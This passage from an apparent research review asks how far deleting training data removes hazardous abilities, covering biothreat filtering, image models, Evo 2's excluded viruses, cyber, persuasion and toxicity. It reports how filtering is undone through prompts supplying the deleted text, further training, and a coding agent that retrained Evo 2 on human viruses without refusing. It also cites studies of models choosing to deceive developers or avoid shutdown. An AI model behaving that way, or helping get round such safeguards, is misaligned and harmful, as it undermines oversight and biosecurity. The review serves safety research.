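
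This confirms, for a hazardous subject, Shumailov and colleagues' general argument that deleted knowledge can return through the prompt. However, the test was easy, because the instructions asked for questions that a non-expert could answer immediately with the abstract. Finding a stated answer in a paragraph takes ordinary reading skill, which the models learned from other text. Applying an unfamiliar idea to a new problem is harder, and Rathi and Radford's filtered models almost always misused medical terms even when the terms appeared in their prompts. Those models were smaller, though, and larger models that read better might have used the terms correctly.

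Unlike filtering, circuit breaking stopped models from answering even when the prompt included the abstract, but further training easily undid it. Combining the two methods protected against each attack separately, but no model withstood further training and the open-book prompt together.

O'Brien and colleagues add that an attacker who can find the right paper to give a model could read it without the model's help. They also see a use for this limitation when a company runs models on its own servers, because it could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users.

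### Why removing a domain has a larger effect

The toy model of redundancy shows how removing a whole domain can bring scores down to chance even though removing one document often changes almost nothing. Suppose again that each document has a 0.3 chance of teaching a fact to the model, and that a filter catches 98% of the relevant documents at random. If 20 documents state the fact, the chance that the filtered model learns it is

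1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.3)^20 ≈ 0.11.

If 1,000 documents state the fact, the chance that at least one gets past the same filter is 0.998. A thorough filter should therefore remove specialist facts that appear in only a few papers but leave widely repeated ones. Most of the biothreat questions are about specialist facts. The filters also removed many harmless documents on related topics, which may have contained the premises for inferring a deleted fact. These experiments therefore don't show what a perfectly precise deletion would do.

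The models also had little knowledge to lose. On the cloze test, the unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues scored 36.3%. If it guessed whenever it had not learned an answer, it had learned only about 15% of them. The team stopped training at this point because the model had reached 50% on the full benchmark. It was weaker than other open models of its size. A model that had learned most of the answers might have learned them from more kinds of text, so filtering might have left more of that knowledge in place.

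Larger tests with published details are hard to find. Rathi and Radford call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data for the open-weights model it released that year. But measuring what the filtering removed requires comparing the model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that such work is too expensive for most academic and nonprofit groups, and that the companies that could afford it reveal little about their training. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, found the positive results hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI and asked for more public research.

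None of these experiments tested whether a model that reasons at length could work out what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues had their models choose among the answers provided, without writing out any reasoning. A reader of O'Brien's post replied that a capable model might reconstruct dangerous knowledge from general physics and chemistry, together with traces of it in the news and fiction that remain in the training data, and suggested asking for it indirectly. The reader acknowledged that language models had so far been poor at this kind of invention and might never manage it, but warned that filtering might not work on models that reason better. Models in late 2026 reason far better than a 6.9-billion-parameter model from 2025.

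Rathi and Radford accept that the trend could reverse in large models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses or from a handful in a prompt. They still expect filtering to help, because a model would have to write a long chain of reasoning to work out a hazardous subject from general knowledge. A monitoring system would then have much more text in which to detect what the model was doing.

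## Image and genome models trained without a category of data

The filters for language models removed a lot of harmless material along with their targets. If a developer removes a narrower category, similar examples stay in the training set, and a model can learn from those instead. This is easy to see in image generators because anyone can compare the generated images with the pictures the developers left out. It is harder to see in a model of DNA because the deleted and retained examples mostly have only the rules of biology in common.

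### Cartoon characters in licensed photographs

In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trained a family of image generators only on images with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse on certain conditions. The larger of the two training sets had about 67 million images, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a longer account of the project. That is less than 3% of the data used to train Stable Diffusion 2, the open model CommonCanvas was meant to match. In side-by-side comparisons, people showed no significant preference between Stable Diffusion 2 and the largest CommonCanvas model.

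The collection contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it does contain holiday photographs from places like Disney World, licensed for reuse by the people who took them. When a user asks for Mickey Mouse by name, the model can draw a figure that a court might find "substantially similar" to him, the standard in American copyright law. Bogen and colleagues attribute this to the photographs. The developers selected pictures by licence, so they could include a photograph that showed the character if the photographer had licensed it.

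In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) also got CommonCanvas to draw SpongeBob SquarePants, Spider-Man and Darth Vader. They describe the SpongeBob imagery as absent from the training data. But their figures include examples of some characters from the dataset, so "absent" probably means only that the official artwork was missing.

Leaving out the unlicensed pictures made CommonCanvas worse at reproducing famous characters. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* compares it with Stable Diffusion 2 on requests that hint at a character without naming one. CommonCanvas's pictures resembled the originals less, although it still produced close likenesses of Elsa from *Frozen* and of Indiana Jones with Harrison Ford's face. It was also worse at drawing particular celebrities, but could still draw some of them. The paper compares selected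 pictures and gives no counts, so the comparisons show the direction of the effect but not its size.

Whether a model can draw a character on request also depends on the captions. It can train on a picture of him and still fail if nothing connects the picture with his name. Few of the licensed pictures came with useful descriptions, so Gokaslan and colleagues had another model, BLIP-2, caption them all. BLIP-2 described a picture of Snoopy as a black and white cartoon dog with black ears. Given that description, CommonCanvas drew a dog that matched it but didn't look like Snoopy.

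This makes CommonCanvas an imperfect test of deletion. BLIP-2 had learned to describe pictures by training on LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images that was also the source of Stable Diffusion 2's training data. If BLIP-2 named Mickey Mouse in a caption, it had probably learned to recognize him from pictures that CommonCanvas was supposed to do without. The text encoder, which converts a user's words into numbers for the image generator, had also trained on LAION captions. The photographs supplied Mickey's appearance, but the unlicensed data may have helped link it to his name. A strict retraining would have to replace both BLIP-2 and the text encoder.

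Another experiment from the project found that deleting images at random had little effect. The researchers trained models with the Stable Diffusion 2 architecture on random subsets drawn from 1.1 billion LAION images. Models trained on 10 million images, about 1% of the total, scored as well on automatic measures of image quality as those trained on the full set. Scores fell only at 1 million images. These measures use ordinary scenes and would not detect the loss of one character, but a character who appears in 1,000 of the original images would still appear in about ten after a random cut to 10 million.

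Thoroughly removing a character from the training data would mean removing much else. Bogen and colleagues consider what a developer would have to delete to be sure that a model can't draw Spider-Man. Deleting the official artwork would not be enough, because photos of people in Halloween costumes also show the character. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form would leave a nearly useless model. Any line between these extremes is partly arbitrary, and the retrained model depends on where the developer draws it.

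The same redundancy weakens a legal defence based on retraining. If a company accused of copying an artist retrains its model without the artist's works and the new model still draws something similar, Bogen and colleagues argue that this does not rule out the works as the cause, because the retained data may include copies or adaptations of them. An artist who shows that the retrained model draws something different has a better case, but not a conclusive one, since chance in training could also explain the difference.

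### Learning a painter's style from a few examples

CommonCanvas could draw Mickey Mouse as soon as its training ended. Another model might lack an ability at that point but acquire it with very little further training. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training an image generator on photographs alone and then teaching it the styles of individual painters.

They started with a large collection of photographs and removed any whose caption contained an art-related keyword, then any that an image-recognition model rated as too similar to art. This left 9.11 million photographs. In a manual check of 10,000 of these, about 0.7% still contained some kind of art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, which implies roughly 65,000 such images in the whole set. They estimate that the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4, their main comparison, included more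 than 191 million such images. They also used a text encoder trained only on text, which avoids one of the possible leaks in CommonCanvas.

For each of 17 artists, Ren and colleagues then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on 9 to 50 of the artist's paintings (about 22 on average). Each caption described the painting's content and ended with a made-up word for the style. The training also penalized changes to the model's output for prompts without that word, so that the style would appear only when the word was used.

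Forty-two people gave 2,242 responses, each time looking at three real paintings by an artist and choosing which of two generated pictures better matched the style. The photograph-only model with its adapter won 76.2% of comparisons with Stable Diffusion 1.4 given only the artist's name. It won 31.5% of comparisons with Stable Diffusion 1.4 using StyleAligned, a method that copies the style of a reference picture without further training. An automatic measure of similarity to the artist's real paintings gave the same ranking.

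| Original training data | How the model received the style | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | Reference picture, no further training | 0.22 |
| Photographs only | Adapter trained on the artist's paintings | 0.34 |
| Web images, including art | Artist's name | 0.22 |
| Web images, including art | Reference picture, no further training | 0.47 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that their model performs on par with models trained on large amounts of art, but their results support a narrower claim. The 76.2% comes from an unequal comparison, in which one model had trained specifically on the artist's paintings and the other was prompted with only a name. In a fairer test, both models had the same kind of adapter and restyled existing pictures, and raters scored them about equally. But when the models were given a reference picture and no further training, the one trained on art scored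 more than twice as high.

Leaving out art therefore greatly reduced what the model could do immediately, but had much less effect on what it could learn from about 22 paintings. Ren and colleagues suggest that ordinary photographs already teach much of what a style requires. They estimated which training images had contributed most to three pictures, each in the style of a different artist. The top results were photographs for Matisse and Lichtenstein, but all five were paintings for Picasso. Three pictures are not much evidence, and such estimates are often unreliable, but a model could plausibly learn about colour, shape and composition from photographs.

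The filtered language models were much slower to relearn what they had missed about biological threats, probably because a style is a single pattern that applies to any subject, so a few paintings can show most of it. Knowledge of a science includes thousands of separate facts, and learning one teaches little about the others.

An artist can keep paintings out of a developer's training set, but anyone with access to the model's weights and a couple of dozen reproductions can add the artist's style to it later. Ren and colleagues accept that restricting training data may not be enough to protect a style.

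Image models can also combine elements they learned from separate pictures. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering one element of a prohibited composite image from the training data gave limited protection for models kept on a company's own servers and none for models whose weights are public.

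### A genome model that never trained on human viruses

Evo 2 is a model of DNA. Like a language model, it predicts the next letter of a sequence from the letters before it. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes versions with 7 and 40 billion parameters, the larger trained on 9.3 trillion letters. The data covers bacteria, plants, animals and many other organisms, and viruses that infect bacteria. The developers left out viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have nuclei, because they planned to release the model openly and did not want it to help anyone design a dangerous virus.

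Brixi and colleagues report three signs that the exclusion worked. The model was poor at predicting the genetic sequences of the excluded viruses. The probabilities it gave to mutated viral proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins function. When the researchers tried to make it generate human virus proteins, the results were effectively random. On bacterial and human proteins, however, its predictions about mutations were competitive with those of leading models built for proteins.

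All three tests examine the model's outputs, which may not show everything it has learned. For example, Alkhatib and colleagues retrained an image classifier without a set of deleted images, and its accuracy on those images fell from 84% to 33%. They also had each model produce a list of plausible labels, with a cut-off chosen so that the list would contain the right label at least 95% of the time on ordinary images. For the deleted images, the retrained model's lists contained the right label almost as often as the original model's. A longer list is more likely to include the right label by chance, so this result overstates what the retrained model had learned, but its first choice alone would have understated it.

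Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, examined Evo 2's internal activity with a set of tests called BioRiskEval. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas used to predict a measured quantity from that activity. Researchers fit the formula on examples with known measurements and then test it on others, without changing the model. If the probe predicts well, the internal activity must contain information related to the quantity, even if the model's outputs don't reflect it.

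One test covered the effects of mutations on proteins from viruses that infect humans. The other covered the virulence of influenza strains, measured by the dose that kills half of a group of mice. As a control, Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to a version of Llama, which had trained on text rather than genetic sequences. Evo 2's probes did 52.8% better than Llama's on mutations and 77% better on virulence. The Llama figures below are approximate because they are calculated from these percentages. All the figures below are correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

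| Test | Evo 2's outputs | Probe of Evo 2 | Probe of Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations | 0.034 | 0.151–0.159 | about 0.10 |
| Virulence of influenza | – | up to 0.46 | about 0.26 |

The probe's result on mutations was about the same as ESM2's, a protein model whose developers had not excluded these viruses. Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 had acquired harmful knowledge in training despite the exclusion. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, an article for general readers by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, says that the knowledge was "never truly gone".

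The correlations for mutations are low in absolute terms. If the data follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a method with a correlation of 0.159 would correctly pick which of two randomly chosen mutations leaves a protein working better about 55% of the time. The figure is 53% for Llama and 51% for Evo 2's own outputs, compared with 50% for guessing. Matching ESM2 therefore means matching a model that also does poorly on this task. The virulence result is stronger, but a correlation of 0.46 still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between strains. Wei and colleagues call the overall correlation for mutations modest, and the article describes it as far too low for reliable misuse.

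### Hidden knowledge or general biology

The results have two possible explanations. Evo 2 may have learned something specific about the excluded viruses from their relatives in the training data, without being able to use it in its outputs. Or the probes may have detected general knowledge of proteins, which applies to viral proteins because they obey the same chemistry as all others. For example, a mutation that stops a protein from folding usually damages it, whether it comes from a virus, a bacterium or a person.

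In either case, "never truly gone" is misleading because Evo 2 was not trained on these viruses. Unless the exclusion missed some of their sequences, any information the model contains about them must come from other genomes. The disagreement is about how specific that information is.

The comparison with ESM2 is also uneven, because the two models were scored differently. ESM2's score came directly from its outputs, without fitting to any examples, while the Evo 2 probe was first fitted to 5,600 measured mutations from the same viral proteins it was tested on. From those measurements, the probe could learn which general features of a protein matter most in these viruses, even if Evo 2 had learned nothing about viruses in particular. To compare the models fairly, researchers would have to fit the same probe to both.

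Llama, which had no training in genetics, reached about two thirds of Evo 2's correlation on mutations and more than half on virulence, which shows how much the measurements alone can contribute. Evo 2's advantage shows that training on genomes helped, but it could have come from what Evo 2 learned about genes from millions of other sequences rather than from anything specific to the excluded viruses.

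Further training on viral genomes restored some of Evo 2's ability to predict them but barely improved the probes. If the probes had been measuring knowledge of these viruses, this training should have helped. Wei and colleagues take the small improvement as a sign that the model already had the knowledge. But it fits at least as well with the idea that the probes relied on general features the model had learned before it trained on any of these viruses.

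The virulence test is harder to interpret because it is so small. The researchers fitted the probe to 37 influenza records and tested it on 332, and 0.46 is the best result from any layer of the model. Related strains often have similar genomes and may be similarly dangerous, so a probe could do fairly well by recognizing which strains are related. Wei and colleagues consider a related objection, that differences between genomes can inflate such results, but say it does not directly apply because they predicted a continuous quantity from whole genomes, not a yes-or-no label. However, a probe can exploit the similarity between related strains whether it predicts a quantity or a label.

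General biology does not fully explain why Evo 2's outputs were uninformative about viral mutations. The outputs were informative about mutations in human and bacterial proteins, so if the same knowledge applies to viruses, they should have been informative there too. The viral sequences may have been so unlike the training data that the output probabilities became too erratic to reflect a single mutation, while the model's internal activity still reflected the mutation's effect on the protein. Nobody has tested this. The most direct test would be to train a second Evo 2 with the viruses included and fit the same probes to both models. If the second model's probes did much better, that would mean the exclusion had removed knowledge the model could not learn from other genomes.

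The present evidence favors general biology as the explanation for most of what the probes found. If so, the exclusion removed much of what was specific to the viruses, as Brixi and colleagues intended, but a stricter filter for viral sequences could not remove the rest. That would require deleting much of the data on ordinary proteins, which would also remove the knowledge that makes the model useful to biologists.

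## Which kinds of hazardous knowledge deletion removes

Excluding viral genomes from Evo 2's training data probably removed much of what was specific to those viruses and left the general biology. Four questions help to predict what deletion will do to other kinds of hazardous knowledge:

1. How many training documents carry it?
2. Does it follow from the retained data?
3. Do harmless tasks train the same skill?
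4. How cheaply can someone supply it later?

A simple formula shows how the answers combine. Let m be the chance that a model learns the knowledge from documents the filter missed, i the chance that it infers the knowledge from retained data, t the chance that it acquires the same skill from harmless tasks, and s the chance that a user, a search tool or further training supplies it later. If these chances are independent,

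P(the model ends up with the knowledge) = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − i)(1 − t)(1 − s).

Deletion fails if any one of the four probabilities is high. In the earlier example, 20 documents state a specialist fact, and a filter that catches 98% of them leaves m at about 0.11. If i is 0.05 and t is 0, the retrained model knows the fact with a probability of about 0.15. An even chance that someone supplies the fact later raises that probability to 0.58.

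### Unique strings

The clearest case for deletion is information like a leaked password or an unpublished genetic sequence. It appears in only one document, the model can't learn it from harmless tasks, and only someone who already has it can give it to the model later. Even without deletion, the model often couldn't recite it, because word-for-word recitation often requires many copies in the training data.

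Deleting a string works only if it appears nowhere else in the training data, and people tend to copy leaked material. A password's owner can make every copy useless by changing the password, but nobody can do this with a genetic sequence. A genetic sequence is also less random than a password. Related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so a model trained on the relatives may be able to predict parts of a sequence it never saw. Deleting the sequence then removes only what is distinctive about it.

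### Specialist facts and data

Deletion can also remove a precise fact from a specialist field if the developer removes nearly all its sources. Filtering out biothreat research reduced a language model's score to chance on one test of such facts. Bogen and colleagues contrast a paper on designing new viruses, which a developer can remove, with the general idea of how to synthesize a toxic molecule.

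The weakness of deletion is that someone can cheaply add the missing facts later. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black tested this on Evo 2 in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, asked Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to train the model further on viruses that infect humans, which Evo 2's developers had left out of its training data. The work took one weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused. Black and others had done the same thing earlier but deliberately didn't publish their dataset, so Lukosiute had the agent build a similar one from public sources.

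The training had a limited effect. Righetti and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters a model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's median perplexity fell from 3.61 to 2.44 on the sequences used for the new training. On similar sequences held back for testing, it fell only from 3.60 to 3.09, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). More than half of the improvement did not carry over to new sequences, although a longer training run might have done better. Righetti and colleagues think the modified model poses little risk, since other public models outperform it. Lukosiute could also use published training code, which did not exist when Black's team spent several weeks doing the work.

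Restoring the data was cheap because the sequences were public. Replacing data that is not public can cost far more. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The archive of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. If a dangerous ability depends on unpublished data of that kind, cheap computing and skilled coding agents will not replace the data. Righetti and colleagues therefore want to restrict access to new datasets on viruses that could cause pandemics.

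It is unclear how often a lack of data is the main obstacle to acquiring a harmful ability. Some narrow but harmful abilities may need very little data, and an agent might assemble a useful dataset from the appendices of published articles. Still, deletion should protect best when a fact is also hard to find outside the training set.

### Practical laboratory skill

Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera gives muscle memory and sense memory as examples and argues that scientists learn such skills from hands-on mentorship, not from reading. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) also describe skill, more than knowledge, as often being the main barrier for an untrained person in biology. If nobody has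 ever written a skill down, a language model can't have learned it by reading, and a developer has no document to delete.

Some practical know-how does get written down, such as when an experienced scientist explains why an experiment failed. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures this written know-how. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), it tests how well a model helps troubleshoot virology experiments and belongs to a group of tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety. eWeek reported that it has 322 questions covering fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279, of which 172 require looking at an image. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it is a proxy benchmark, like the biothreat questions in earlier experiments. It measures knowledge relevant to the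 risk, not whether anyone could carry out an attack.

Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, evaluated 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) questions that need no image, the best score rose more than fourfold over that period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists.

A model that gives good answers does not necessarily make a beginner good at laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five tasks based on a virology workflow, some with language models and some without. Those with a model were about 1.4 times as successful across the tasks, but the uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made no difference. Models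 from late 2026 might help more, but a high VCT score doesn't measure hands-on skill.

It is unknown where models acquire the part they do have. It could come from the methods sections of papers and from discussions among virologists, in which case a thorough filter would remove it. It could also come from general biology combined with practice at working back from a symptom to a cause, which a model gets from car repair forums and software bug reports. The fourfold rise in scores is weak evidence for general ability, because the virology literature can't have grown nearly that much in two and a half years, though newer models may also have trained on a larger share of it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that a model built for programming did no better than similarly capable open models at finding errors in laboratory protocols. This is a small piece of evidence on the other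 side, since skill with code, at least, does not seem to carry over automatically.

The closest thing to a deletion test involves gpt-oss, the open-weights models that OpenAI released in 2025 after filtering hazardous biology out of their training data. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model scored above the human average of 40% on 350 unpublished virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. So a filter for hazardous biology can leave a model with plenty of practical knowledge. The results don't show how much knowledge the filter removed, because OpenAI published no comparison with the same models trained on unfiltered data, and the models could search the web, apart from a list of blocked sites.

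A proper test would give the VCT to two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. The pairs that O'Brien and colleagues trained are probably too weak for this, since both models might fail for lack of general ability.

### Software attacks

An attacker can exploit a published software flaw or look for an unknown one, and deleting training data affects the two very differently. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) use the standard terms "N-day" for a flaw that is public but that some users have not yet fixed on their devices, and "zero-day" for a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about.

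Knowledge of N-days consists of precise facts, many of them obscure, so deleting security bulletins and discussions of them should remove much of it, as with specialist facts in biology. But this would not help for long, because the fix for a flaw shows where the flaw was. Xiao and colleagues compare the fix to a roadmap. Any attacker can put it into a prompt and ask what it changed. For flaws published after its training ended, a model is in the same position as it would be after a perfect deletion. It has never seen a document about them, but an attacker can supply one in seconds.

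Developers can't delete documents about a zero-day vulnerability because the training data has none. A model that finds such a vulnerability is generalizing, so to prevent this, a developer would have to delete whatever taught the model to find flaws.

Models became much better at computer security in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable" in this area. Anthropic limited access to the model and started Project Glasswing, in which companies and other organisations use it to find and fix flaws in important software before similar models become widely available. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. When testers told it to and gave it network access, Mythos Preview carried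 out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, whereas the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginners' tasks.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the model's security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. This is plausible because a programmer looking for a mistake to fix does almost the same work as an attacker looking for one to exploit, and Project Glasswing depends on that overlap. If so, deleting material about attacks would leave most of the ability in place.

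The statement does not settle the matter, because it covers the tasks the model was trained to do and not the text it was trained on. Training data drawn from a large share of the web presumably includes security textbooks, conference talks and thousands of reports on past flaws, which may have taught the model what kinds of mistake to look for. Measuring how much this text contributes would require training a strong coding model without it and comparing that model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data. No developer has published such a comparison. Deleting all code would work, since talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, could barely program. But it would also remove programming, one of the main uses of language models.

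### Persuasion and deception

People use the skills behind persuasion in almost everything they write to one another. A persuasive writer has to work out what the reader believes, choose reasons that fit and present them well, and a model can learn this from advertisements, court speeches, advice columns and novels. Deception also requires keeping track of what the other person knows, and the plots of most detective stories depend on this.

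If a developer deleted manuals on manipulation, the model might be unable to name particular techniques or describe well-known frauds. It could still write a convincing letter from a false charity, because that takes the same ability as writing one for a real charity. Nobody appears to have tested this by training a language model without persuasive writing, and it is hard to see what text would remain. Even if the deletion worked, a few examples might restore the ability, just as an image generator learned the painters' styles from about 22 paintings each.

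### Knowledge and tendencies

Hazards can also come from how a model tends to behave. O'Brien and colleagues succeeded in filtering biology, but two other teams that filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text sometimes ended up with less safe models. O'Brien's team proposed that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data. In their view, it does not work for propensities, such as a tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests, because a model can behave in these ways without knowing anything precise.

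In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), one of the two teams, rated web pages for harm and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, one on ordinary data and another only on pages with the safest rating. They then taught the models to refuse harmful requests, and finally trained them on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but often weaken a model's refusals. Afterwards, the model trained on ordinary data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one trained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it.

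Adding text reduced compliance more than removing it did. Compliance fell to 33.6% when Maini and colleagues also included harmful pages that another model had rewritten in an educational style. Examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and lessons about why certain things are harmful lowered it to 20.0%.

These figures measure how well refusals survive later training, which is not quite the same as the tendency a model gets from pretraining. Before training on the mathematics problems, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The safest pages also cover fewer subjects than the full dataset, so the filtered model may have differed in other important ways. The 5-point difference is therefore modest evidence that filtering backfires, though it counts against the idea that filtering alone makes a model safe.

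Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They scored the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100, before and after several attempts to reduce it. Comparing the model whose data was 10% forum posts with the model that had none shows what deleting the posts would do.

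| Method of reducing toxicity | Toxicity with 10% forum posts | Toxicity with no forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 41.4 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 29.1 | 32.1 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 27.5 | 38.9 |
| Weak steering | 16.3 | 36.3 |
| Strong steering | 2.6 | 19.8 |

Leaving out the forum posts lowered the model's toxicity by only 8 points when no other method was used to reduce it. The model still produced toxic text, presumably because it could learn to do so from hostile language on ordinary web pages and because the test prompts invited toxic replies. With every method of reducing toxicity, however, the model trained on the posts ended up less toxic than the one trained without them. This benefit was greatest when the posts made up about 10% of the training data, and it shrank at higher percentages.

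Li and colleagues explain this by how models represent concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in its internal activity, and steering shifts the activity along that direction while the model writes. When a model has more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. The researchers measured this overlap, or entanglement, for a concept i as

E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j,

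where v(i) is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a tiny artificial model, a concept that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell as its share of the data grew. If toxicity is rare, its direction may partly coincide with the directions for harmless concepts, and a push away from toxicity then disturbs those as well.

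The advantage of training on the posts is clearest with weak steering, where both models still predicted ordinary text about equally well (a loss of 2.65 with the posts and 2.63 without). Strong steering raised the loss to 3.23 in the model trained on the posts and 2.88 in the other, so part of the first model's very low toxicity came with a decline in its general ability.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their hypothesis by attacking two of the models that Maini and colleagues had trained, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to further training on harmful answers, and it was much more likely to comply when the prompt included examples of such answers. Filtering had strongly protected against relearning biology, so the weaker protection here supports the hypothesis. But a single pair of small models can't establish it, and these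 models also differed in size and training from the biology models.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to misbehave partly from training on text about AI systems that misbehave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. For the filtered model, they removed most discussion of AI and most stories about malevolent machines, about 9% of the pretraining data. For two other models, they kept all the data and added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. These documents matched some of the scenarios but not others.

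| Training data | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering substantially reduced the model's tendency to choose misaligned actions, but much of the tendency remained, and adding good examples worked far better. A model that picked actions at random would choose the misaligned one 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% is close to no preference and does not show that reading about AI had made it malevolent. The tests also used simple written choices, and the models were not capable enough for tests of what they would actually do.

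Tendencies also take little training to instill. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of good examples by adding them only in the last 1% of training. After the usual training in helpfulness and safety, the resulting model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen good examples throughout. Adding bad examples late also made models more misaligned, so anyone who can train a model further can probably undo the effect of filtering.

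These results suggest that O'Brien and colleagues identified a real pattern, but that their distinction between knowledge and tendencies is slightly off. Some knowledge survives filtering, such as a chemical reaction that every textbook describes, while some tendencies should be removable. Deleting the documents that Souly and colleagues planted and retraining would presumably remove the unusual behaviour they taught, because nothing else in the training data taught it. Discussion of AI is an intermediate case, because it is a recognizable category but only one of many influences on how a model acts. In all these cases, the result depends on how many documents teach something and whether harmless text also teaches it. Deletion works badly for toxicity and compliance, which many documents teach, including harmless ones. It works well for the details of a virology paper, which appear in few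 documents and rarely in harmless text.

The four questions don't cover one difference between tendencies and facts. Developers usually train a model to behave well after pretraining, and results from Maini and colleagues and from Li and colleagues suggest that removing all the bad examples from the pretraining data can make this harder. Removing facts doesn't seem to cause a similar problem, since a model can refuse to discuss a pathogen without knowing how it works.

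### Whether removing one step is enough

In the cases so far, deletion removes less of a skill the more general the skill is. A developer might answer that this doesn't matter, because a harmful project fails if any one of its steps fails. Suppose a project has ten steps and a model can help a user through each with a probability of 0.90. The chance of completing all ten is 0.90 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Now suppose that one step depends on the specialist fact from the start of this section, and that deletion lowers the model's chance of supplying it to 0.15. The chance of completing the project falls to about 6%, although the model is as capable as before at the other nine steps. On this view, a developer can leave general chemistry, coding and reasoning alone and look for the few scarce facts that the rest of the project depends on.

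This is the best argument for deletion as a safety measure, and it doesn't require a perfect filter. But it only works if the missing fact stays missing. If there is an even chance that a search or a more knowledgeable person supplies it, the probability that the model has the fact rises to 0.58, and the project's chance of success goes back up to about 22%, nearly two thirds of what it was before deletion. A capable model may also work the fact out or find a way to do without it. If a second method reaches the same goal using a different fact, the developer has to remove both facts, and may not know that the second method exists.

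Deletion should hinder beginners more than experts, who need less help from a model in the first place. A beginner may not realize that a step is missing, and a filtered model can't point it out. The model may even give a confident wrong answer, as when one trained without medical text gave bullying as the cause of botulism. An expert would notice the gap and know where to find the missing information.

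The protection from deleting data is also likely to shrink as models get better at inference and search. It should last longest for unpublished facts that only an experiment can establish.

### The cases compared

The confidence ratings below are judgments based on how directly anyone has tested each case and, where no test exists, how strong the argument is.

| Case | Likely result of deletion | Evidence | Confidence |
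|---|---|---|---|
| Unique strings | Disappear if no copy remains | Theory and retraining experiments on rare examples | High |
| Specialist facts | Mostly disappear if nearly all sources go, but return cheaply if the sources are public | Models trained without biothreat research or medicine; the Evo 2 experiment by Righetti and colleagues | Moderate to high |
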